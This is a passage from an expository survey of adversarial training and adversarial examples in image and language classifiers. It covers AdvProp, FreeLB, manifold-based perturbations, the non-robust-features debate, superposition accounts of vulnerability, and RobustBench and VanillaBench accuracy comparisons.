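| AdvProp | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

Separate normalization turned a loss into a gain for all four networks, but it made much less difference for the largest EfficientNet. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy was 84.5% after ordinary training, 85.1% after training on both kinds of image with shared normalization, and 85.2% with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suggest that a powerful network can represent both kinds of image without separate statistics. To support this, they ran clean images through the auxiliary layers, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points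 for the smallest EfficientNet and only 1.9 for the largest. However, ResNet-200 is also large and still lost accuracy with shared normalization, so they conclude that the architecture probably matters too.

AdvProp's gains require much more computation. With a five-step attack, each batch takes seven forward and backward passes instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) limited the original method to 15 epochs to match the computation used in ordinary training, and its accuracy fell sharply to 66.8%. The paper proposes a version that needs less computation because it changes how the method generates and uses adversarial examples.

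Xie and colleagues designed AdvProp to improve image recognition and tested it on clean, corrupted and unusual images, but not against adversarial attacks. Its gains therefore don't show that a single network can be both more accurate than an ordinarily trained one and robust to attacks.

### Perturbed embeddings in language models

Researchers have often found that adversarial training improves accuracy on text, whereas it reduced accuracy in image experiments. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) perturbed the embeddings of language models while fine-tuning them (adapting an already trained model to a particular task). They wanted better accuracy on ordinary text, so it didn't matter that the perturbed embeddings rarely correspond to real words.

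FreeLB begins with a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ and takes $K$ projected gradient steps. Standard PGD training would use only the final perturbation to update the weights. FreeLB also computes the gradient with respect to the weights at every step, which the same backward pass provides at almost no extra cost, and makes one update with the average. If $X$ is the list of embeddings, it approximately minimizes

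$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L(\theta,\, X + \delta_t,\, y)$$

FreeLB trains the model on perturbations of several sizes and strengths instead of only the strongest. When a language model uses dropout, FreeLB keeps the same units switched off for all $K$ attack steps, so that every step attacks the same network.

On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa-large only from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues also report that FreeLB did better than standard PGD training and two faster variants. Both models had learned from a large amount of text before fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show what adversarial training would do to a language model trained from scratch.

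### Corrupted images and new tasks

Xie and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-B7 on three altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered but difficult photographs. Stylized-ImageNet removes the original textures and keeps the overall shapes. The ImageNet-C figure is a relative error, so lower is better, while the other two are accuracies.

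| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial, shared normalization | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (error) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

These gains are much larger than the 0.7-point gain on ordinary ImageNet images. Smaller networks gained less on the difficult photographs. EfficientNet-B3 improved by only 0.1 points on ImageNet-A.

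Dong Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training makes networks better at handling corruptions that affect fine detail, such as noise, but worse at handling those that affect broad patterns, such as fog or low contrast. Average accuracy over many corruptions can therefore hide a loss on some of them.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on the most severe level of similar corruptions. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD was 84.3% accurate on clean images and 75.2% on corrupted ones. A network trained against several norms with a method called MSD withstood ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks slightly better, but its accuracy fell from 82.9% on clean images to 45.8% on corrupted ones. A fault in the test might explain part of this fall. On a set of milder changes, the MSD-trained ResNet-18 scored 48.0% and a wide network trained the same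 way scored 85.8%, an implausibly large difference. The comparison also includes no ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training helped or hurt.

The evidence is more favourable when a network moves to a new task. In transfer learning, researchers train a network on a large dataset such as ImageNet, then use its internal features for another dataset, with or without further adjustment. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), by Hadi Salman and colleagues, compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 classification tasks, as well as on finding objects in images and tracing their outlines. The robust networks consistently matched or outperformed the ordinary ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

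So a network's ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully determine how useful its features are for other tasks. Adversarial training may discourage features that help on one dataset but not on others. Transfer learning includes further training on the new task, so these results provide little evidence about how a robust network would perform on shifted images without that training.

### Perturbations along the data manifold

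*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, explains why training on some perturbations should improve accuracy, while training on others may not. The explanation assumes that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Shifting or rotating a handwritten digit slightly keeps the image on this surface, but brightening a border pixel that is always black moves it off.

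To test the idea on images with a known manifold, Stutz and colleagues generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes in size and slant. They attacked networks with PGD and then looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

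They also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. An encoder turns the image into a short code $z$, a decoder turns codes back into images, and the attack perturbs the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\; \text{dec}(z+\zeta),\; y\big)$$

Each class has its own encoder and decoder, which should keep the true label unchanged. These examples were harder to find and usually required larger changes in pixel values. The changes were also meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

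An error on an adversarial image that stays on the data manifold is an ordinary generalization error, because the image could have appeared in the test set. Training on these images therefore works like adding new labeled data where the network is weakest, and Stutz and colleagues report that it improved clean accuracy. Training on perturbations that leave the manifold constrains the network where no test image lies, which may require more training data and network capacity without making any test image easier to classify.

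This account fits the earlier finding that margins measured along the main directions of variation in the data predict test accuracy better than ordinary input margins. Perturbations that aren't constrained to a manifold can still improve accuracy, as they did in AdvProp and virtual adversarial training, perhaps because they limit overfitting in general.

In practice, nobody knows the manifold of natural photographs, and a learned decoder only approximates it. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their decoder limited the examples for CelebA, a set of face photographs.

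They also argue that robustness against ordinary attacks doesn't have to conflict with accuracy. They trained the same architecture on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that more data improved clean accuracy without making the network less robust. This is weak evidence for ordinarily trained networks, since an attack with their budget of ε = 0.3 already succeeds on nearly every MNIST digit. They conclude that adversarial training on larger training sets can produce a network that is both robust and accurate.

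### How much recent methods recover

The best-known methods for improving the balance reweight the loss or add unlabeled data. Newer ones also change how the two kinds of training interact. The Generalist method in *Generalist++* trains two copies of the same network, one on clean images and one on adversarial ones. After each step it adds a small share of their mixed weights to a third network:

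$$\theta_{\text{global}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{global}} + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adversarial}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Later in training, it regularly copies the third network's weights back into the other two so they don't drift too far apart. Because the clean and adversarial networks train separately, each can use its own learning rate and weight decay.

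In *Robust Alignment*, another group, Wang and colleagues, combined weaker perturbations for images near the decision boundary with a penalty on inconsistent predictions. The table compares each method with the PGD training results from the same paper, all on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method and network | Clean, PGD training | Clean, new method | Robust, PGD training | Robust, new method |
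|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, ResNet-18 | 84.3% | 89.1% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Generalist, wide residual network | 87.3% | 91.0% | 46.1% | 52.9% |
| Robust Alignment, ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| Robust Alignment, wide residual network | 87.5% | 87.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |

If ordinary training reaches roughly 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, Generalist recovered a little under half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, while Robust Alignment recovered less than a tenth. Both also improved robust accuracy, so they didn't simply trade robustness for clean accuracy.

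Part of Generalist's advantage may come from averaging weights over time, which helps even when all the training is adversarial. The *Robust Alignment* comparisons include a slightly different ResNet-18 trained with PGD and such averaging, and it reached a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a robust accuracy of 49.9%. That network was more robust than the ResNet-18 trained with Generalist, but less accurate on clean images. The two papers' PGD baselines differ by more than two points in robust accuracy, so a small improvement over one baseline might not be an improvement over the other.

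On ImageNet, Generalist recovered much less clean accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy from 35.0% to 35.9%. Its clean accuracy was still about 11 points below the 76.7% of Xie and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the highest clean accuracy of these methods on CIFAR-10. Each network is trained on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed at several budgets. A wide residual network reached 94.2% accuracy on clean images, 89.0% at 1/255, 69.4% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is close to that of ordinary training. Its accuracy at 8/255 is lower than that of either method's wide network in the table, but the comparison is approximate because training and testing differed.

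The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy remains unresolved. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that published robust models have substantially lower clean accuracy, even compared with ordinary models of the same architecture, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

### Conditions that separate gains from losses

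Adversarial training is most likely to improve clean accuracy when the perturbations suit the network's capacity, the loss includes clean images, and labeled data are scarce. The ResNet experiments show that, in networks with batch normalization, using separate statistics for clean and adversarial images can also determine whether accuracy improves.

The best limit on perturbation size depends on the network. With AdvProp, EfficientNet-B0, the smallest of the family, was 77.6% accurate with a limit of 1/255 and 77.1% accurate with a limit of 4/255. EfficientNet-B7 did better with the larger limit, reaching 85.2% compared with 85.0% at 1/255. Raising the limit to 6/255 increased B7's accuracy to 85.3% with separate normalization but lowered it from 85.1% to 85.0% with shared normalization. Earlier ImageNet experiments that found only drops in accuracy had used limits of up to 16/255 and weaker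 networks.

Training with visible perturbations can improve accuracy. In virtual adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbation size that gave the best accuracy produced images that Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption". Larger perturbations reduced accuracy because the network had to give stable predictions for images that would never occur.

Mixing clean images into adversarial training protects clean accuracy but can reduce robustness. In the *Generalist++* experiments, giving clean and adversarial images equal weight raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.3% and lowered its robust accuracy from 44.4% to 40.1%. When *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* doubled the weight of clean images in its mixture, clean accuracy rose slightly for both networks tested. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.5% to 44.9%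 for the ResNet-18 but fell from 48.3% to 46.6% for the wide network.

Xie and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples for 175 epochs and then finished on clean images. EfficientNet-B3 recovered almost all of the 3.5 points of accuracy it had lost, ending 0.2 points below its accuracy with ordinary training, and EfficientNet-B7 ended 0.3 points above. Xie and colleagues didn't report whether the networks kept any robustness after this final stage.

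Training set size has a less regular effect. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped most with small training sets, and results on language tasks partly agree. With RoBERTa-large, FreeLB raised the score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment with 8,500 training sentences, from 67.6 to 71.1. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has 393,000 training examples, it raised accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.6%. But on MRPC, a paraphrase task with just 3,700 examples, FreeLB slightly lowered BERT-base's accuracy, from 84.8% to 83.5%.

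## Experiments on altered datasets

Most training experiments keep the images fixed and vary the attack, the loss or the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead altered the training images, trained networks on them in the ordinary way, and tested the networks on unaltered images. They concluded that adversarial perturbations often change patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label.

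### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

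$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and non-robust useful features. In the earlier example, one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so its correlation with the label is 0.90. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. The average of the 10,000 weak features has a correlation of 0.95 after rescaling, and a perturbation of the same size reverses it to −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor the robust feature.

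### A training set of robust features

Ilyas and colleagues built their first dataset from CIFAR-10 in four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let $g(x)$ be the outputs of its second-to-last layer, which the final layer turns into logits.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent until its internal representation is close to that of $x$, by minimizing $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$.
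4. Store the result $x_r$ with the label $y$.

The robust network's features now predict the label about as well as before. Any other pattern in $x_r$ should come from the random starting image, which is unrelated to $y$. This assumes that the gradient steps don't change those patterns.

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, with ℓ2 budgets.

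| Training | Clean | Robust, ε = 0.25 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust-feature images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust-feature images produced a fairly robust network, even though it never trained on attacks against its own weights. Longer PGD attacks and a Carlini-Wagner loss lowered its robust accuracy by at most two percentage points. Other architectures gave the same results, so the images don't simply encode the weights of the first network.

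The new network inherited only part of the robustness. At ε = 0.25, one version was 77.3% accurate on its altered training images, 62.5% on test images altered the same way, and 48.3% on the original test images. The drop comes partly from a generalization gap and partly from the difference between altered and natural images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such a network with AutoAttack in ℓ∞ and found only limited robustness. The original measurements used ℓ2, so the change of norm may explain some of the disagreement.

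### A training set that looks mislabeled

For the second dataset, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and attacked every training image with 100 steps of PGD, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They perturbed each image toward a target class $t$ and stored the result with the label $t$. They chose the target at random in one version and always used the next class in the list in the other. In that second version, bird images were labeled "cat" and deer images "dog", and nearly every label looks wrong to a person.

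They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. A network that had learned the features a person sees would call new birds "cats" and score close to zero. The table also shows accuracy against the shifted labels, and the results when a robust network generated the perturbations.

| Network that was attacked | Target | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
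|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 63.3% | – |
| Ordinary | Next class | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | Random | 25.2% | – |
| Robust | Next class | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. When each training image was perturbed toward the next class and relabeled as that class, the new network relied on the invisible perturbation more often than on the visible object, although both predicted the training label equally consistently. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random target classes and 64.4% with the next class as the target, compared with 96.6% after training on the original images.

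The theory predicts that networks trained this way have almost no robustness, because they depend on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. The closest measurement comes from the control network in the first experiment, which had 87.7% clean accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy.

The experiment also addresses a weakness in the definition of useful, non-robust features. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) points out that a feature can meet the definition because it mixes a robust feature with a useless one. Suppose $f$ measures the shape of a digit and adds a large multiple of a border pixel that is always black. On real digits $f$ equals the shape measurement, but an attacker can reverse $f$ by brightening the pixel. A new network would learn nothing about real digits from a perturbation of that pixel. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and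 colleagues (2019) accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that networks trained on the relabelled images couldn't have generalized if the attacks had changed only the useless part.

### Transfer between networks

If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features fools both. The linear explanation attributes transfer to similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had measured transfer between two maxout networks on MNIST, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. FGSM examples made for the ordinary network gave the adversarially trained one an error of 19.6%. Examples made for the adversarially trained network gave the ordinary one an error of 40.9%, compared with 89.4% on examples made for itself. We would expect these results if adversarial training had made the second network rely on different features.

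The 19.6% error rate is also higher than the 17.9% that the adversarially trained network had on its own FGSM examples, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. The network was probably less robust than the 17.9% figure suggests.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a more specific prediction by training five architectures on the next-class dataset, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. An architecture that learned more from this dataset should use features closer to the ResNet-50's, so an ordinarily trained version of it should be easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The results followed this pattern, though the sample was small.

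### How removing features costs accuracy

On this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by discouraging the model from using features that help on unaltered images. It also leaves less usable information in each training image, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning can need more data.

Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier uses the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which favour features with little variance. For small ℓ2 budgets, and with a limit on the average size of the perturbation instead of its size on each input, robust training keeps $\mu$ but replaces Σ with

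$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where λ falls as the budget grows. The added multiple of the identity matrix matters most for features with little variance, so the classifier relies on them less.

Take $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ with variances of 1 and 0.01. The second feature shifts only slightly between the classes but is very precise.

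| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 0.25 |
| Robust, λ = 10 | (0.84, 1.46) | 90.8% | 0.67 |

The same change in the weights widens the typical margin and lowers the accuracy, but this conflict isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution on which ordinary training learns an accurate but fragile boundary, while robust training learns a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one.

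### Leaks and learning from errors

The journal *Distill* published several replies with new experiments. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined the random-target dataset. Visible features have no correlation with a random label before the attack, but an attack towards "cat" may make every image very slightly more cat-like even in robust features, and a new network could learn from that small change.

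To test this, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on those features alone. It was 23.5% accurate on real test images when trained on the random-target set and 6.8% when trained on the next-class set. At least some of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets can therefore come from robust features. The next-class result is less open to this explanation, because the robust features in that set point to the wrong class.

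In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabeled, and it still generalized to the original test set. He argues that the adversarial experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such errors also reveal features. If a model labels a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, a new network can learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake. This seems right, but then the evidence for invisible features comes from the small size of the perturbations, since learning from wrong labels isn't enough by itself.

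### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and no other. He trained a ResNet-18, $f$, and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from different random starts. His attack then minimized

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target $t$, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct label $y$. A pattern that generally predicts $t$ would raise the second term, so the attack has to exploit weaknesses specific to $f$.

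Nakkiran tested the examples on newly trained networks, then used those examples to repeat the next-class experiment. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ2.

| Attack | Success on $f$ | Success on a new network | Retrained, correct labels | Retrained, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
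| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran trained networks on non-transferable adversarial examples, in which perturbed images of birds, for instance, were labeled "cat". The networks learned only the features a person would see, so they classified new birds as cats. Even when the perturbations came from ordinary PGD in ℓ∞, the retrained network followed the visible object more often than the perturbation. The strong preference for non-robust features in the original experiment therefore depends on the set-up.

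He also constructed a problem with no non-robust features. The images are entirely black (−1) or entirely white (1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, its prediction changed on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping after one epoch gave a robust network, so it was memorizing the wrong labels that destroyed the margin.

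Engstrom and colleagues replied that removing a network's faults wouldn't be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They said they had never claimed that all such examples come from useful features. They added that the new examples fit their account of transfer, since perturbations that don't transfer to other networks also give those networks nothing to learn from.

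Both sides can be right. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on almost every image within the same budget as PGD, so the boundary of $f$ was also close in directions that carry no useful information. Increasing the margin in those directions shouldn't reduce clean accuracy, but increasing it in the directions of useful non-robust features probably will, unless the network can replace those features with robust ones.

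### Comparison with the linear explanation

Linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in a logit, and the feature account explains why the weights respond to those changes. Both explanations hold for the classifier in the Gaussian example and for the earlier logistic regression model for 3s and 7s, whose weights classify digits accurately but make no sense to a person.

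Even the relabelling result is compatible with the linear explanation. If networks trained on the same task resemble one linear classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized, a perturbation along that classifier's weights would contain information about the classes, and a new network could learn from it.

The linearity and feature accounts differ most clearly on remedies. If linearity were the main cause, less linear networks should be more robust. Ilyas and colleagues object that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust, and that some adversarial examples violate local linearity. Adversarial training even makes robust networks more linear around images by reducing curvature there. If the feature account is right, changing the data can make a network robust without changing its architecture or training method, as the first experiment showed.

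### Other ways of learning

Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features are useful in general. They built robust-feature and non-robust-feature datasets as in the first experiment, and trained networks on them with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. They then used a linear classifier to measure how much information the learned representations contained about the classes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy as a share of the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

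| Data and learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, with labels | 88% | 65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion model | 86% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive learning | 79% | 43% |

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, so the network has little reason to learn a faint pattern, even one that predicts the class well. Adversarial examples made for one learning method rarely fooled networks trained with another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This limits the original claim but doesn't refute it, because the definition of non-robust features requires only that they correlate with the label.

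### Interference between overlapping features

A newer proposal places the weakness in how networks store features. A layer with $m$ units has only $m$ perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than $m$ features if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, a later layer that measures feature $j$ obtains

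$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Interference is the sum of what other features add to the measurement of a target feature. It stays small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the measurement. This can happen even when every feature involved is robust and meaningful by itself.

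Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were active less often, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions and generally became easier to attack. However, vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

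Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a full-sized network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s with different levels of robustness. These autoencoders try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few active features. They reconstructed the outputs of the more robust networks better, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a network that had discarded its non-robust features would also be easier to reconstruct, so this test can't distinguish reduced superposition from the loss of non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling result by supposing that perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn.

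Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any perturbation. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most. A linear network passes this evidence through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When they fixed the number of units and added classes, robust accuracy fell. This is good evidence that overlap between features can cause vulnerability on its own.

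PGD's perturbations also matched the predicted directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients.

Stevinson and colleagues tested how attacks transfer between networks by varying how often evidence for different classes occurred together, which affects how a network arranges its features. When the evidence was independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. Networks trained on the same data could therefore share weaknesses even without non-robust features, while weaknesses like those Nakkiran exploited might come from the way features overlap in one particular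 network.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer before the logits. They compared each attack's effect on the logits of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. The high correlation with two units is partly built in, because two numbers then determine all ten logits. The two-unit network was also less accurate on clean images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit network.

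Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay had a similar effect. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These figures describe the pattern of successful attacks, not how easily attacks succeed. When the network could use more dimensions, overlap between the class directions explained little of that pattern. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

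## Comparisons across published models and tests on people

Most of the training experiments compared a few networks from one research group. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has collected robust networks from many groups since 2020 and runs the same test on all of them. Its results show how much robust accuracy has grown and how far robust networks still trail standard ones in clean accuracy. Networks can also be compared with people, because a perturbation within the budget is supposed to leave an image recognizable.

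### How RobustBench admits and scores networks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept a defence into RobustBench only if it meets three conditions. Its gradients with respect to the input must generally be nonzero, the same input must always give the same output, and classifying an image must not involve an optimization loop. These conditions rule out the main kinds of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. A defence that breaks them may still be robust, but a fixed set of attacks wouldn't measure its robustness reliably.

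*RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, made AutoAttack the standard test and invited other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially on networks flagged because AutoAttack may overestimate their robustness. The leaderboard ranks networks by best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any accepted test.

In early April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network was from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table shows this network and several others from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists and the ImageNet figures in *VanillaBench*. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by suppressing small deviations of its internal features from their averages. Adaptive smoothing combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

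| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Network trained with 50 million generated images | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
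| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 38.72% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Vision transformer with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to improve the best network on both CIFAR datasets. An adaptive attack then lowered the robust accuracy of the network with MeanSparse to slightly below that of the network without it. The ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may also be too high. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) used a different set of attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images and measured robust accuracy of 58.5% for a MeanSparse network and 58.3% for another leading network.

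Wang also reports a higher CIFAR-10 result than the leaderboard's. Replacing the final layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares distances to class prototypes raised its robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. But Wang acknowledges that the new layer obscures gradients, so the reliability of the gain depends on how well Wang's own attack handles this. The history of MeanSparse is a reason to wait for tests with other attacks before accepting the result.

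### Progress since 2018

The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench. The current leader is 6.5 points better on clean images and almost 30 points better under attack. Robustness and clean accuracy have therefore risen together across published networks, although the later networks are also larger and were trained on far more images.

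Extra images account for much of this progress. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same large architecture with and without additional photographs. The photographs raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. The top ten networks on the CIFAR-10 list all either trained on 20 million to 300 million generated images or include a network that did. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, so a network can appear in the "no extra data" category after training on thousands of times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains.

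### The accuracy cost in VanillaBench

RobustBench doesn't show how accurate each architecture would have been after ordinary training. Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* takes the clean accuracy of 186 networks on RobustBench and subtracts the published accuracy of ordinarily trained networks. It uses several reference points, including the best ordinarily trained network of any architecture and one with the same architecture.

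Many architectures had no published ordinary result, so he used a related architecture instead. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ list, 41 had an exact match, 55 had a substitute and two had neither. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Data and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap, exact or related architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
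| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The average gap in the first row grows to 12.0 points when the comparison is with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network of any architecture, which is 99.5% accurate. About a third of that gap therefore comes from using weaker architectures. Only two of the 184 networks with a match were more accurate than their ordinary counterpart, both by less than half a point.

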